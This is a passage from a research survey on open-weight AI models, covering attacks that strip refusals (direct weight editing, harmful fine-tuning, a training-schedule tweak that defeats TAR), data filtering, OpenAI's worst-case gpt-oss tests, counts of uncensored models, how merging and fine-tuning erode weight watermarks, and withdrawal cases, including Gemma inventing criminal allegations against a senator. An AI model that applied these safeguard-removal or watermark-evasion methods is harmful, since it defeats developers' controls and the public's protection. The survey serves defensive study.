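TAR did best, but its lead is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper Kuo and colleagues report success rates of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for what they describe as the same attack. They also counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit succeeded, which favours the attacker, but ten variants chosen in advance using separate questions still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

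SEAM's developers had prepared for an attacker who would train the model, so an attacker who skipped the training avoided the trap. Kuo and colleagues propose a defence that includes direct editing in the safety training. Adding it to existing defences reduced the success of these attacks by a modest 10% to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which examined three other open models, also criticises testing against fine-tuning alone, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources.

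### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Because knowledge in a model's weights is hard to lock away, a developer can try to keep it out during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The team left the text unfiltered for one model and removed text on topics related to biological weapons for others.

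Their filter works in two stages, so that the slower check has to read only a small part of the text:

1. **Keyword search.** A language model compiled a list of terms from 24,453 biology documents. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, pass without further checks.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores the rest for dangerous content. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold.

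The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

In practice, the team preferred removing too much to removing too little. They dropped every document that the keyword search flagged from the main training text, 8.42% of the total. For one filtered model, they used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, and for another they used keywords alone throughout. The filtering took little computing, but that measure leaves out the many harmless documents it discarded, including useful biology.

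O'Brien and colleagues also revised WMDP's biology questions, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored at the level of guessing. The team found no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology.

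The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter was built to catch. The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the defences added after training. The main such defence was circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful topic and had been the most tamper-resistant method in earlier tests.

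The filtered models also passed the kind of test that RepNoise and TAR had failed. Fine-tuning them on ordinary Wikipedia text left their dangerous knowledge unchanged, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. So a company that fine-tunes a filtered model for its own purposes will not restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and the two defences together resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

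This weakness matters less when the knowledge is in a single paper, as a recipe might be. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. Their argument is weaker for knowledge scattered over many papers, which someone has to recognise and piece together. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models. If it is true, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one.

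The 10,000-step result is also a defender's claim, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models. But their attack was larger than any in the earlier studies they compared it with, and they published the models so that others could attack them too. The models were also small and not competitive with the best models of their size, and an exam on biology facts is only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

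Filtering training data appears to work best when a developer can remove a whole field of science or engineering, and to work poorly against simple tendencies such as offensive language. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro supports that doubt, since removing material on cyberattacks only slightly reduced the model's hacking ability.

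### OpenAI's tests of modified gpt-oss models

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and test how dangerous the model would be without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model that had come with a report of such tests.

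The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this attacker and rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data from public and internal sources, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

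They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The clearest change was on long-form questions about creating biological threats, where refusal training had hidden the model's ability without reducing it. The released model scored zero on these questions because it refused to answer, while the modified one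 beat the human expert baseline.

Extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

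OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Other open models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training. But their estimate of absolute danger may be too low, because they used fairly small datasets and simple tools and did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each new release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the risk can become high without any single release looking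 significant.

The results also apply to only one model, from August 2025. Within a year, the open-weight Kimi K3 had carried out a complete attack on a different simulated network, without the special training that Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss.

The gpt-oss tests also produced the main counterexample to *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had filtered the training data for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two performed about equally on biology, so the cut had no clear effect.

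This was not a controlled experiment, since o4-mini is a different model. It also tested a much weaker measure than the one O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*. Documents on the same topic repeat one another, so a model trained on half of them is probably still exposed to most of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant text, and their models were far smaller. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering may decide whether it works, but developers seldom publish enough of them for a precise comparison.

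### Why steps are a poor measure of effort

The ten thousand steps of the *Deep Ignorance* attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost at around $200. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The amount of work in a single step also varies widely with the size of the model, the number of examples in a batch and the length of each example.

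Larger models cost more to attack. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, the $200 attack would cost about $87,000 on a model with three trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would deter a hobbyist, but it is a small fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. The $87,000 estimate is a guess, because nobody knows whether larger models need more steps or fewer. The essay's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size.

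An attacker who does not know the right settings may have to pay for many runs, and 40 runs at $200 each would cost $8,000. Teaching a filtered model about a dangerous subject requires suitable text as well as computing. Wallace and colleagues thought a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology data. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

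Only one attacker has to remove a safeguard, because that person can publish the modified weights for everyone else to download for free. A safeguard that costs $8,000 to remove may stop many individuals from removing it themselves, but it protects the public only until someone pays and shares the result. Developers would therefore give a clearer picture if they reported the money, time, data and expertise an attack required, as well as the number of steps.

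### Testing against attacks that do not exist yet

An experiment can prove that a safeguard fails, but it cannot prove that the safeguard would withstand attacks that were not tried. Qi and colleagues compare safeguard testing to the rating of household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The researchers want developers of AI safeguards to limit their claims in the same way, by stating the attacker's tools and the test conditions.

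A downloaded model is harder to protect than a safe because the attacker has a private copy, can work on it for years and can make a fresh copy after every failure. New tools will also appear, while the safeguard stays the same. So far, defences have not covered even the existing tools. The two methods that Kuo and colleagues used against SEAM and TAR were well known before the test.

Researchers can partly prepare for unknown attacks by finding out why a safeguard works. Qi and colleagues noticed that TAR made the first few steps of harmful training unstable, which often spoiled the attack. This suggested that steadier training would defeat TAR, and a small change to the training schedule did. A defence that depends on such a quirk will probably fail once someone finds the quirk, even if it passed every earlier test.

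There is more reason to expect filtering to last, because no future attack can bring out knowledge that the model never acquired. The attacker has to supply that knowledge. This may become easier as models get better at searching and can read more text at once, and the prompt experiments in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that filtering would then protect less. A capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless material, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

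OpenAI's approach assumes from the start that a safeguard will fail, so nobody has to predict how. It does require a good estimate of what the model could do after the failure, and better training methods or tools may later make the same weights more capable. A developer can allow for this by releasing a model only if its modified versions fall well short of the danger level.

Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute consider data filtering and full-access audits, in which testers can modify the model, two of the most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. They describe this as a best guess that further research could change. The two techniques also work well together, since an audit can check whether the model still has the knowledge that the filter was meant to remove.

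## What can be observed of open models after release

Experiments show what someone could do to a downloaded model, but developers, regulators and researchers have to piece together what people actually do from download counts, public derivatives, hosting companies' records and reports of harm. After the download, a copy that runs offline on a private machine appears in none of these sources. Much else could be observed, but nobody has measured it or published the results.

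### Downloads, hosted use and applications

Hugging Face shows how many times people downloaded each model in the past month. OpenAI's model page there, *gpt-oss-120b* (2025), showed 3,626,226 downloads in September 2025. A copy of the page from March 2026 shows 4,624,125, a rise of 28%.

The 4.6 million downloads do not show how many people were using the model. A company can download the weights once and serve a million customers, while an automated system may download the same files each time it starts a new machine. The count also excludes copies that people pass to each other.

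The public figures also don't show change over time. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) notes that the hub's data service gives only a total for each model, so researchers who want a trend have to save the numbers themselves at intervals. They could cover most downloads by following a few hundred models, since 249 of the 714,018 models in that study accounted for 80% of downloads.

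Hosting companies have better information because they know which version they run and how much their customers use it. Some of this is public, such as OpenRouter's chart of the requests and tokens it handles for gpt-oss-120b over time. But OpenRouter lists several companies that host the model, and its chart leaves out customers who go to them directly. Each company knows only its own traffic. A regulator could get much of the missing information by asking the main hosts for usage by model version, though volume alone would not show what people use the model for.

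Researchers can also find some of the software that people build on a model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the names of models on Hugging Face. They confirmed that 167,959 applications loaded a model rather than just mentioning one. Their search covered only public code written in Python, so it missed products whose makers keep the code private.

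### Family trees built from declared parents

When people upload a model derived from another to Hugging Face, they can add a tag identifying the parent model and how they changed it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these tags for all 1.86 million models then on the hub and traced them from child to parent to reconstruct family trees. One tree, starting from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 models over five generations.

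The trees show a model's parent only if the uploader declared it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share of derivatives that name one must be higher, but neither study establishes by how much.

Even the number of recorded links between models and their parents is uncertain. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counted 3.02 million links among about 1.86 million models in a July 2025 snapshot of the hub. If only 30% of those models named a parent, the ones that did would have more than five parents each on average. Merged models have several parents, but they are much rarer than other derivatives, so the data may include some links more than once.

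Estimates of how many models are documented also conflict. Horwitz and colleagues write that over 60% of models have no model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model, whereas Laufer and colleagues found that 67% have one. The second figure is more reliable because Laufer and colleagues retrieved about 1.25 million cards themselves. A model with a card may still be poorly documented, since the shortest card contained 11 characters. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as those of models derived from it, and about 30% of derived models had cards whose wording suggested that a program had written them.

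Model cards often omit information a safety researcher would want. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. Without that information, it is hard to guess whether fine-tuning by a modifier weakened the model's original refusals. The paper also cites research finding that maintenance on the hub is mainly "perfective", a software term for improving something that already works rather than correcting faults.

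### Lost licences and attribution

Checking licences is one way to measure how much information is lost as models pass from one party to another. The permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD let anyone reuse a work, provided they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models with these labels and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice.

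Attribution was often lost too. Among models trained on datasets that came with the proper documents, 72% omitted the dataset's copyright notice, though this figure comes from only 58 links between datasets and models. In the same audit, 74.2% of GitHub applications had both a licence text and a notice of their own. Software developers have had decades to form this habit, which suggests that model uploaders' poor record is a matter of practice and could improve.

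A second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application to check whether licence terms were passed on. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Some AI licences prohibit certain uses, such as surveillance. When a model had a licence of this kind, the application built on it kept the same kind of licence in only 4.2% of cases, so the label that the next user would read usually omitted the developer's conditions.

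Both audits could follow only models that declare their training data, and just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do. The rest may have better or worse records.

### Why a wrong parent blocks a warning

Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous medical advice in one language. Many fine-tuned versions will have inherited the fault. If their uploaders named the parent model correctly, the hub could find these versions and put a warning on each page. It would miss any version with a missing or incorrect parent tag, and that version's users might see the developer's announcement without realizing it applied to them. The hub could also needlessly warn users of a sound model that was wrongly tagged as a derivative.

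If a model lacks the tag naming its parent, the original developer can't use tags to trace that model or any later generation derived from it. If, hypothetically, uploaders named the parent correctly 70% of the time, independently of each other, the developer could trace 70% of its model's direct derivatives, 49% of the next generation and 34% of the one after that. Long chains matter in practice, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had gone through two or more rounds of modification.

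Even a correct tag does not show whether a derivative has its parent's fault. The tag gives only the parent's author and name, so if the developer uploads corrected weights under the same name, it does not show which version the derivative came from. Further training may also have removed the fault or made it worse, so someone has to test the derivative.

### Models published without safeguards

The most detailed count of models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for words that suggest such removal, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed every upload by 15 prolific publishers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified 12,360 of the 17,727 results as connected with the removal of safeguards. Those 12,360 were uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026.

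| Type of upload | Number |
|---|---|
| Models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges that include such models | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

Excluding datasets, these uploads are about 0.4% of the more than three million public models now on the hub. But people have published about 338 new originals a month since November 2025, when removal became easier, up from about 89 a month before then. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, which matter because they run on ordinary computers.

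These counts are approximate. No person checked GPT-5's classifications, so their error rate is unknown. The search would have missed models with innocuous names and descriptions, and it did not cover other hubs. 10a Labs counted uploads, so a model uploaded in several formats may have been counted more than once.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the relationships between models, instead of keywords, to identify uncensored ones. Hugging Face had 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing them all on a single machine, at a minimum of ten minutes each, would have taken over 13 years. The researchers instead used metadata to build a network of 17,104 models and their datasets. They started with 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and some labelled datasets, then trained a program to classify the rest by their connections in the network.

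The program identified 11,598 models as uncensored. The team tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all were uncensored, which suggests that fewer than 4% of the 11,598 were false alarms. The test doesn't show how many uncensored models the program missed.

Lin and colleagues' total is close to the one from 10a Labs, but it includes models that never had safeguards. Their most popular example is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release with over 19 million downloads. A developer that wants to know how often people strip its safeguards should use the narrower count from 10a Labs.

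Neither count measures harm. A study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so some still refuse many of them. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The company classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% as open to both legitimate and harmful uses.

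### Working back from reports of harm

Unlike the other sources, incident reports record the harm done. They are most informative when investigators can identify the tools involved. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Identification is harder with text because a phishing email does not normally contain a record of the model that wrote it. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 212 malicious AI services that identified eight underlying models. In their own search of AI-tool directories, they found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Such searches find services that advertise to customers, but not a criminal who runs a model alone and never gets caught, so a low number of incidents is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

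### Watermarks in the weights

Watermarks could help investigators identify the model behind a text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model chooses each token, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose green. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of text without the watermark should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text of that length with 80 green tokens almost certainly came from a watermarked model.

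The operator of a hosted model can watermark its text by making the model favor certain "green" tokens during generation. Someone who runs an open model can skip this step, so the developer has to train the preference for green tokens into the weights by teaching the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. Another method, GaussMark, adds a small random pattern to some of the weights, and a detector later tests whether a text fits that pattern.

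Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such watermarks survive ordinary changes to a model. They watermarked the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, modified it in several ways and generated 100 texts after each modification. The table gives the share of these texts that the detector recognised at a threshold where it wrongly flags 5% of unwatermarked texts.

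| Change to the model | Trained-in green tokens | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Setting half of the weights to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merge made up mostly of the original | 4% | 10% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

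Both watermarks survived compression well, since compression is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Casper and colleagues cite this study as evidence that compression can make watermarks undetectable, but its figures do not show this for these two methods. Merging and full fine-tuning damaged the watermarks much more, and people do both for ordinary reasons, without trying to hide anything.

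Merging with the unwatermarked original is a severe test, because modifiers usually merge models that descend from the same watermarked release. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tested more typical merges and developed the first watermark designed to survive them. At each training step, they temporarily mixed the model with the original and adjusted the weights so that the mixture would produce watermarked text. This raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points with one common merging method. Fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects.

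Rare misuse is hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose an investigator scans a million texts, 1,000 of which came from a fine-tuned version of the watermarked model. A detector that recognises 25% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 250 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Watermarks are more useful for checking a particular source, such as an app that will generate as many texts as the investigator wants. They would still identify only the model family, because every derivative that keeps the watermark has the same one.

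### Inferring parentage from weights

Researchers with access to the weights can compare them for signs that two models are related. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative tends to resemble its parent much more closely than an unrelated model does. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

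Comparing two models takes little computation, but comparing every pair among *n* models requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4.5 trillion for three million models. Researchers can skip most of these, for instance by comparing only models of the same design and size. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a hub like Hugging Face with current methods would still take millions of comparisons.

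The work would also have to continue as new models are uploaded. Horwitz and colleagues say Hugging Face grows by over 100,000 models a month, or about 3,300 a day. Checking each new upload against 1,000 possible parents would take 3.3 million comparisons a day. A hub could make fewer comparisons by checking only against its most popular models, and it would probably still find the parents that matter most for a safety warning.

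Some relationships between models are hard to detect at any scale. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods mostly assume a single parent, so they do not handle merges. Distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's answers, can pass on behaviour between models of different designs whose weights cannot be compared directly. People who modify a model can also hide its origin, for example by rearranging the units inside the network. This changes the order of the weights without changing what the model does, which would defeat a simple number-by-number comparison.

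These tools only help investigators who can get the model's weights. If an app's developer keeps its model secret, investigators can see only the app's answers. Casper and colleagues mention a recent method that infers a model's heritage from its behaviour, which might help in such cases.

### Cryptographic proof of training

A developer could also provide evidence of how it trained a model. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that it left certain harmful documents out of the training data, or carried out a particular round of safety training, while keeping the data private. A company that received the model through several intermediaries would then not have to trust each intermediary's description of it.

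Casper and colleagues consider mathematical proofs about a model's training impractical for large models today because they would have to cover trillions of pieces of data and billions of weights. Current research also focuses mostly on simple properties, such as whether the training data included a given document. It is much harder to express "this model learned to refuse dangerous requests" in a form that can be verified mathematically. A proof for the original model also would not cover later changes, so anyone who modified the model would need to supply a new one.

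### How hubs moderate uploads

Hubs can act on some of this information. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face's content policy prohibits uncensored models, but the company does not screen them out in advance and intervenes only when users report them. Casper and colleagues say that hubs struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies.

The number of new models makes checking them harder, but may not make it impractical. If each installation took ten minutes, installing 3,300 new models a day would keep about 23 machines busy around the clock, which a large company could afford. The biggest models need far more hardware, though, and testing how easily someone could tamper with each model would cost much more. Hubs could start with the models people download most.

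Deciding what to remove is harder, because a model that answers every question can serve a fraudster, a novelist or a researcher who studies refusals, and no one can tell which from its files. If a hub removed models because of their names or descriptions, uploaders could switch to blander wording, and researchers who rely on the original wording would have trouble finding the models too.

Removing models from a hosting platform leaves many copies in circulation. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

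10a Labs argues that acting against the few accounts that produce most compressed copies would have more effect than acting against the many original publishers. This is plausible in the short term, but compression is largely automated and others could take over the work. No hub appears to have published a test of the idea.

A hub that deletes a model's page may also delete the model's description and parent tag, which makes the model's derivatives harder to trace. The hub could avoid this by removing only the weights and keeping a page that explains why and lists known derivatives.

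### Unmeasured and unobservable use

Many of the gaps could be closed if hubs and hosting companies published data they already have or could collect. Others would remain.

| Question about a faulty model | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| How many requests do hosting companies send to the faulty version? | The hosting companies, from their own records |
| How many public derivatives does it have? | Hubs and researchers, by combining tags with comparisons of weights |
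| How many of those derivatives still have the fault? | Anyone with enough computing power to test them |
| How many copies are running on private machines? | Only the owners |
| What are people doing with the private copies? | Only the owners, unless the results come to light |

Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and research laboratories hold many more models in private repositories than the public hubs do. Surveys could give a rough idea of how many organisations still run an old version, which would help a developer decide whether to send more reminders. But people who misuse a model have good reason not to answer, so a developer cannot estimate their number from the responses.

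## Cases of open models corrected or withdrawn after release

The public withdrawal of a faulty model usually leaves a notice and some press coverage, and often a copy that someone else has uploaded, though private copies can't be observed. The best-documented cases date from April 2024 to October 2026 and involve language, image and speech models.

### WizardLM-2 and a missed test

In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers in China published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down within hours because the team had skipped a check that Microsoft required before every release. Nobody had reported a fault in the models. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which quotes the news site The Information, the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve each model after testing whether it could, for example, create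 violent or disturbing content.

The WizardLM team explained the removal in a reply on Hugging Face, writing that it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. It promised to finish the test quickly and then re-release the models. About a year later, its Hugging Face page showed a newer research paper but no re-release. In May 2025 the team appeared to have left Microsoft for Tencent, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*.

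Several people downloaded the weights in the few hours before Microsoft deleted the model and uploaded them again to Hugging Face and GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft's team had published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute them.

In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the hosting company OctoAI described launching the most capable version of WizardLM-2 almost as Microsoft was withdrawing it. OctoAI continued to offer the model afterwards. It used the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to change the model behind that name often. Customers who knew only that name could easily have missed that Microsoft had withdrawn the model they were using. However, OctoAI published its own toxicity results, so an outside company did some of the testing that Microsoft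 had missed.

The withdrawal came before the team had uploaded the version with 70 billion weights, which it had announced for the following days, so nobody outside the team had a copy to share.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a more serious problem, and its developer took much longer to act. Runway created the model in 2022 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train such generators, contained links to child sexual abuse images. The researchers also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

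LAION removed its dataset immediately. Eight months later it published a cleaned version without more than 2,000 links to suspected child abuse images, as ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The cleaned version did not change models already trained on the old data. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw those models from distribution.

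Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, the same week that LAION announced its new dataset. A few days earlier, the researcher David Evan Harris had asked the company why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. The company did not mention abuse images in its explanation, so it is unclear how much the Stanford findings influenced the decision.

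A community copy soon appeared on the same hub. Its uploader last updated it on 7 September 2024, just over a week after Runway removed the model. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.36 million monthly downloads for this copy. A companion model for editing parts of an image had another 476,000. The hosting company DeepInfra still listed the model on its page *Stable Diffusion v1-5* in September 2025.

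Another archive, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and a match means the two files are identical. A hub could use hashes to block exact copies of a withdrawn model. But the archive also contains a version converted to lower precision, which would not be blocked because its hash is different.

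The archive includes a note that Runway took down the original page and that the model is several generations old, but it has no mention of the Stanford report. People who looked for the original found only an error message, so they did not learn about the report either. In July 2025, a Hugging Face forum user called aki0327 mistook this message for a problem with the licence agreement and asked for access. Another user suggested the community copy.

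### VibeVoice and its replacement

Microsoft withdrew a second model in September 2025 and this time published a more restricted successor. VibeVoice-TTS can turn text into up to 90 minutes of spoken conversation between up to four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August, according to the log in *VibeVoice* (2025), and removed the code eleven days later because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". In its notice, Microsoft did not specify the misuse or how often it had happened, though it warns on the same page that realistic synthetic speech can be used for impersonation, fraud and disinformation.

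Microsoft published VibeVoice-Realtime on 3 December, 89 days after the removal. The new model needs a voice prompt, a sample of the voice it should speak in. Microsoft (2025) supplied these prompts in an embedded format, as ready-made numerical files, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks". Users could choose from the voices provided but had to contact the company for a custom one. Microsoft added voices in nine more languages later that month.

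VibeVoice-Realtime is the clearest example among these cases of correction by replacement, though Microsoft did not present it as a repaired version of the old model. It starts speaking within about 0.3 seconds but generates only around ten minutes of speech, so someone who makes hour-long podcasts with several voices cannot simply switch to it.

The old model remained easy to find. In 2026, Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, although Microsoft had disabled the online demonstration. In August 2026, Hugging Face hosted a larger, 7-billion-parameter version that had been copied from someone else's copy. Running either version requires code as well as weights, and brenth82's *ViPodspeak* preserves the code that Microsoft removed. It also adds unofficial fine-tuning tools, so the old model gained abilities after Microsoft had abandoned it.

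Microsoft's log does not record how many users moved to VibeVoice-Realtime, and nobody appears to have counted how many derivatives did. The only hints are anecdotes from Hacker News, where one commenter called the withdrawn 7-billion-parameter model the most impressive speech generator they had run locally, and another complained that the new model added random music and mishandled special characters.

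### Gemma in Google's AI Studio

Google's withdrawal of Gemma in 2025 closed only one way of accessing the model. According to *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and supported them with links to news articles that did not exist. She published a letter to Google's chief executive on Friday 31 October. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models, as Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

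According to Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended. Developers kept their access through the API, and copies of the weights on other people's machines did not change. Three weeks later, the senator wrote to Google again, complaining that it had not given a meaningful answer.

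The removal made sense as a response to accidents, because members of the public are more likely than developers to believe an invented news story. But it did not fix the fault in the model, so a company that had built a public chatbot on downloaded Gemma weights could still have exposed its users to similar fabrications. The company would have had to learn of the problem from the press.

### A modified version of GLM-5.3

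In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that a third party had stripped of its safeguards and advertised for offensive hacking, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Z.ai had published the original model in August, so the modified version had been available for at most about two months.

In November, the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Its policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, and the removed model's name may have made that purpose unusually easy to prove. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann,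 who develops a tool for removing safeguards, argues that a model without safeguards is an "answering machine" and does not necessarily have a harmful purpose.

### Halting downloads

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that a developer cannot roll back an open release, but thinks halting downloads can still slow a model's spread. Casper and colleagues also expect a model to become much less accessible when its developer stops providing it. Both claims are hard to check against the cases because that requires knowing how available the withdrawn models would have been if their developers had kept providing them.

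All the withdrawn models remained easy to get. WizardLM-2 was on its developer's page for only a few hours, but other uploaders still offered copies. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 recorded millions of downloads more than a year after Runway removed the model. Calculating how many downloads the removal prevented would require the figures for Runway's page just before it was taken down and an estimate of how far interest in such an old model would have fallen anyway.

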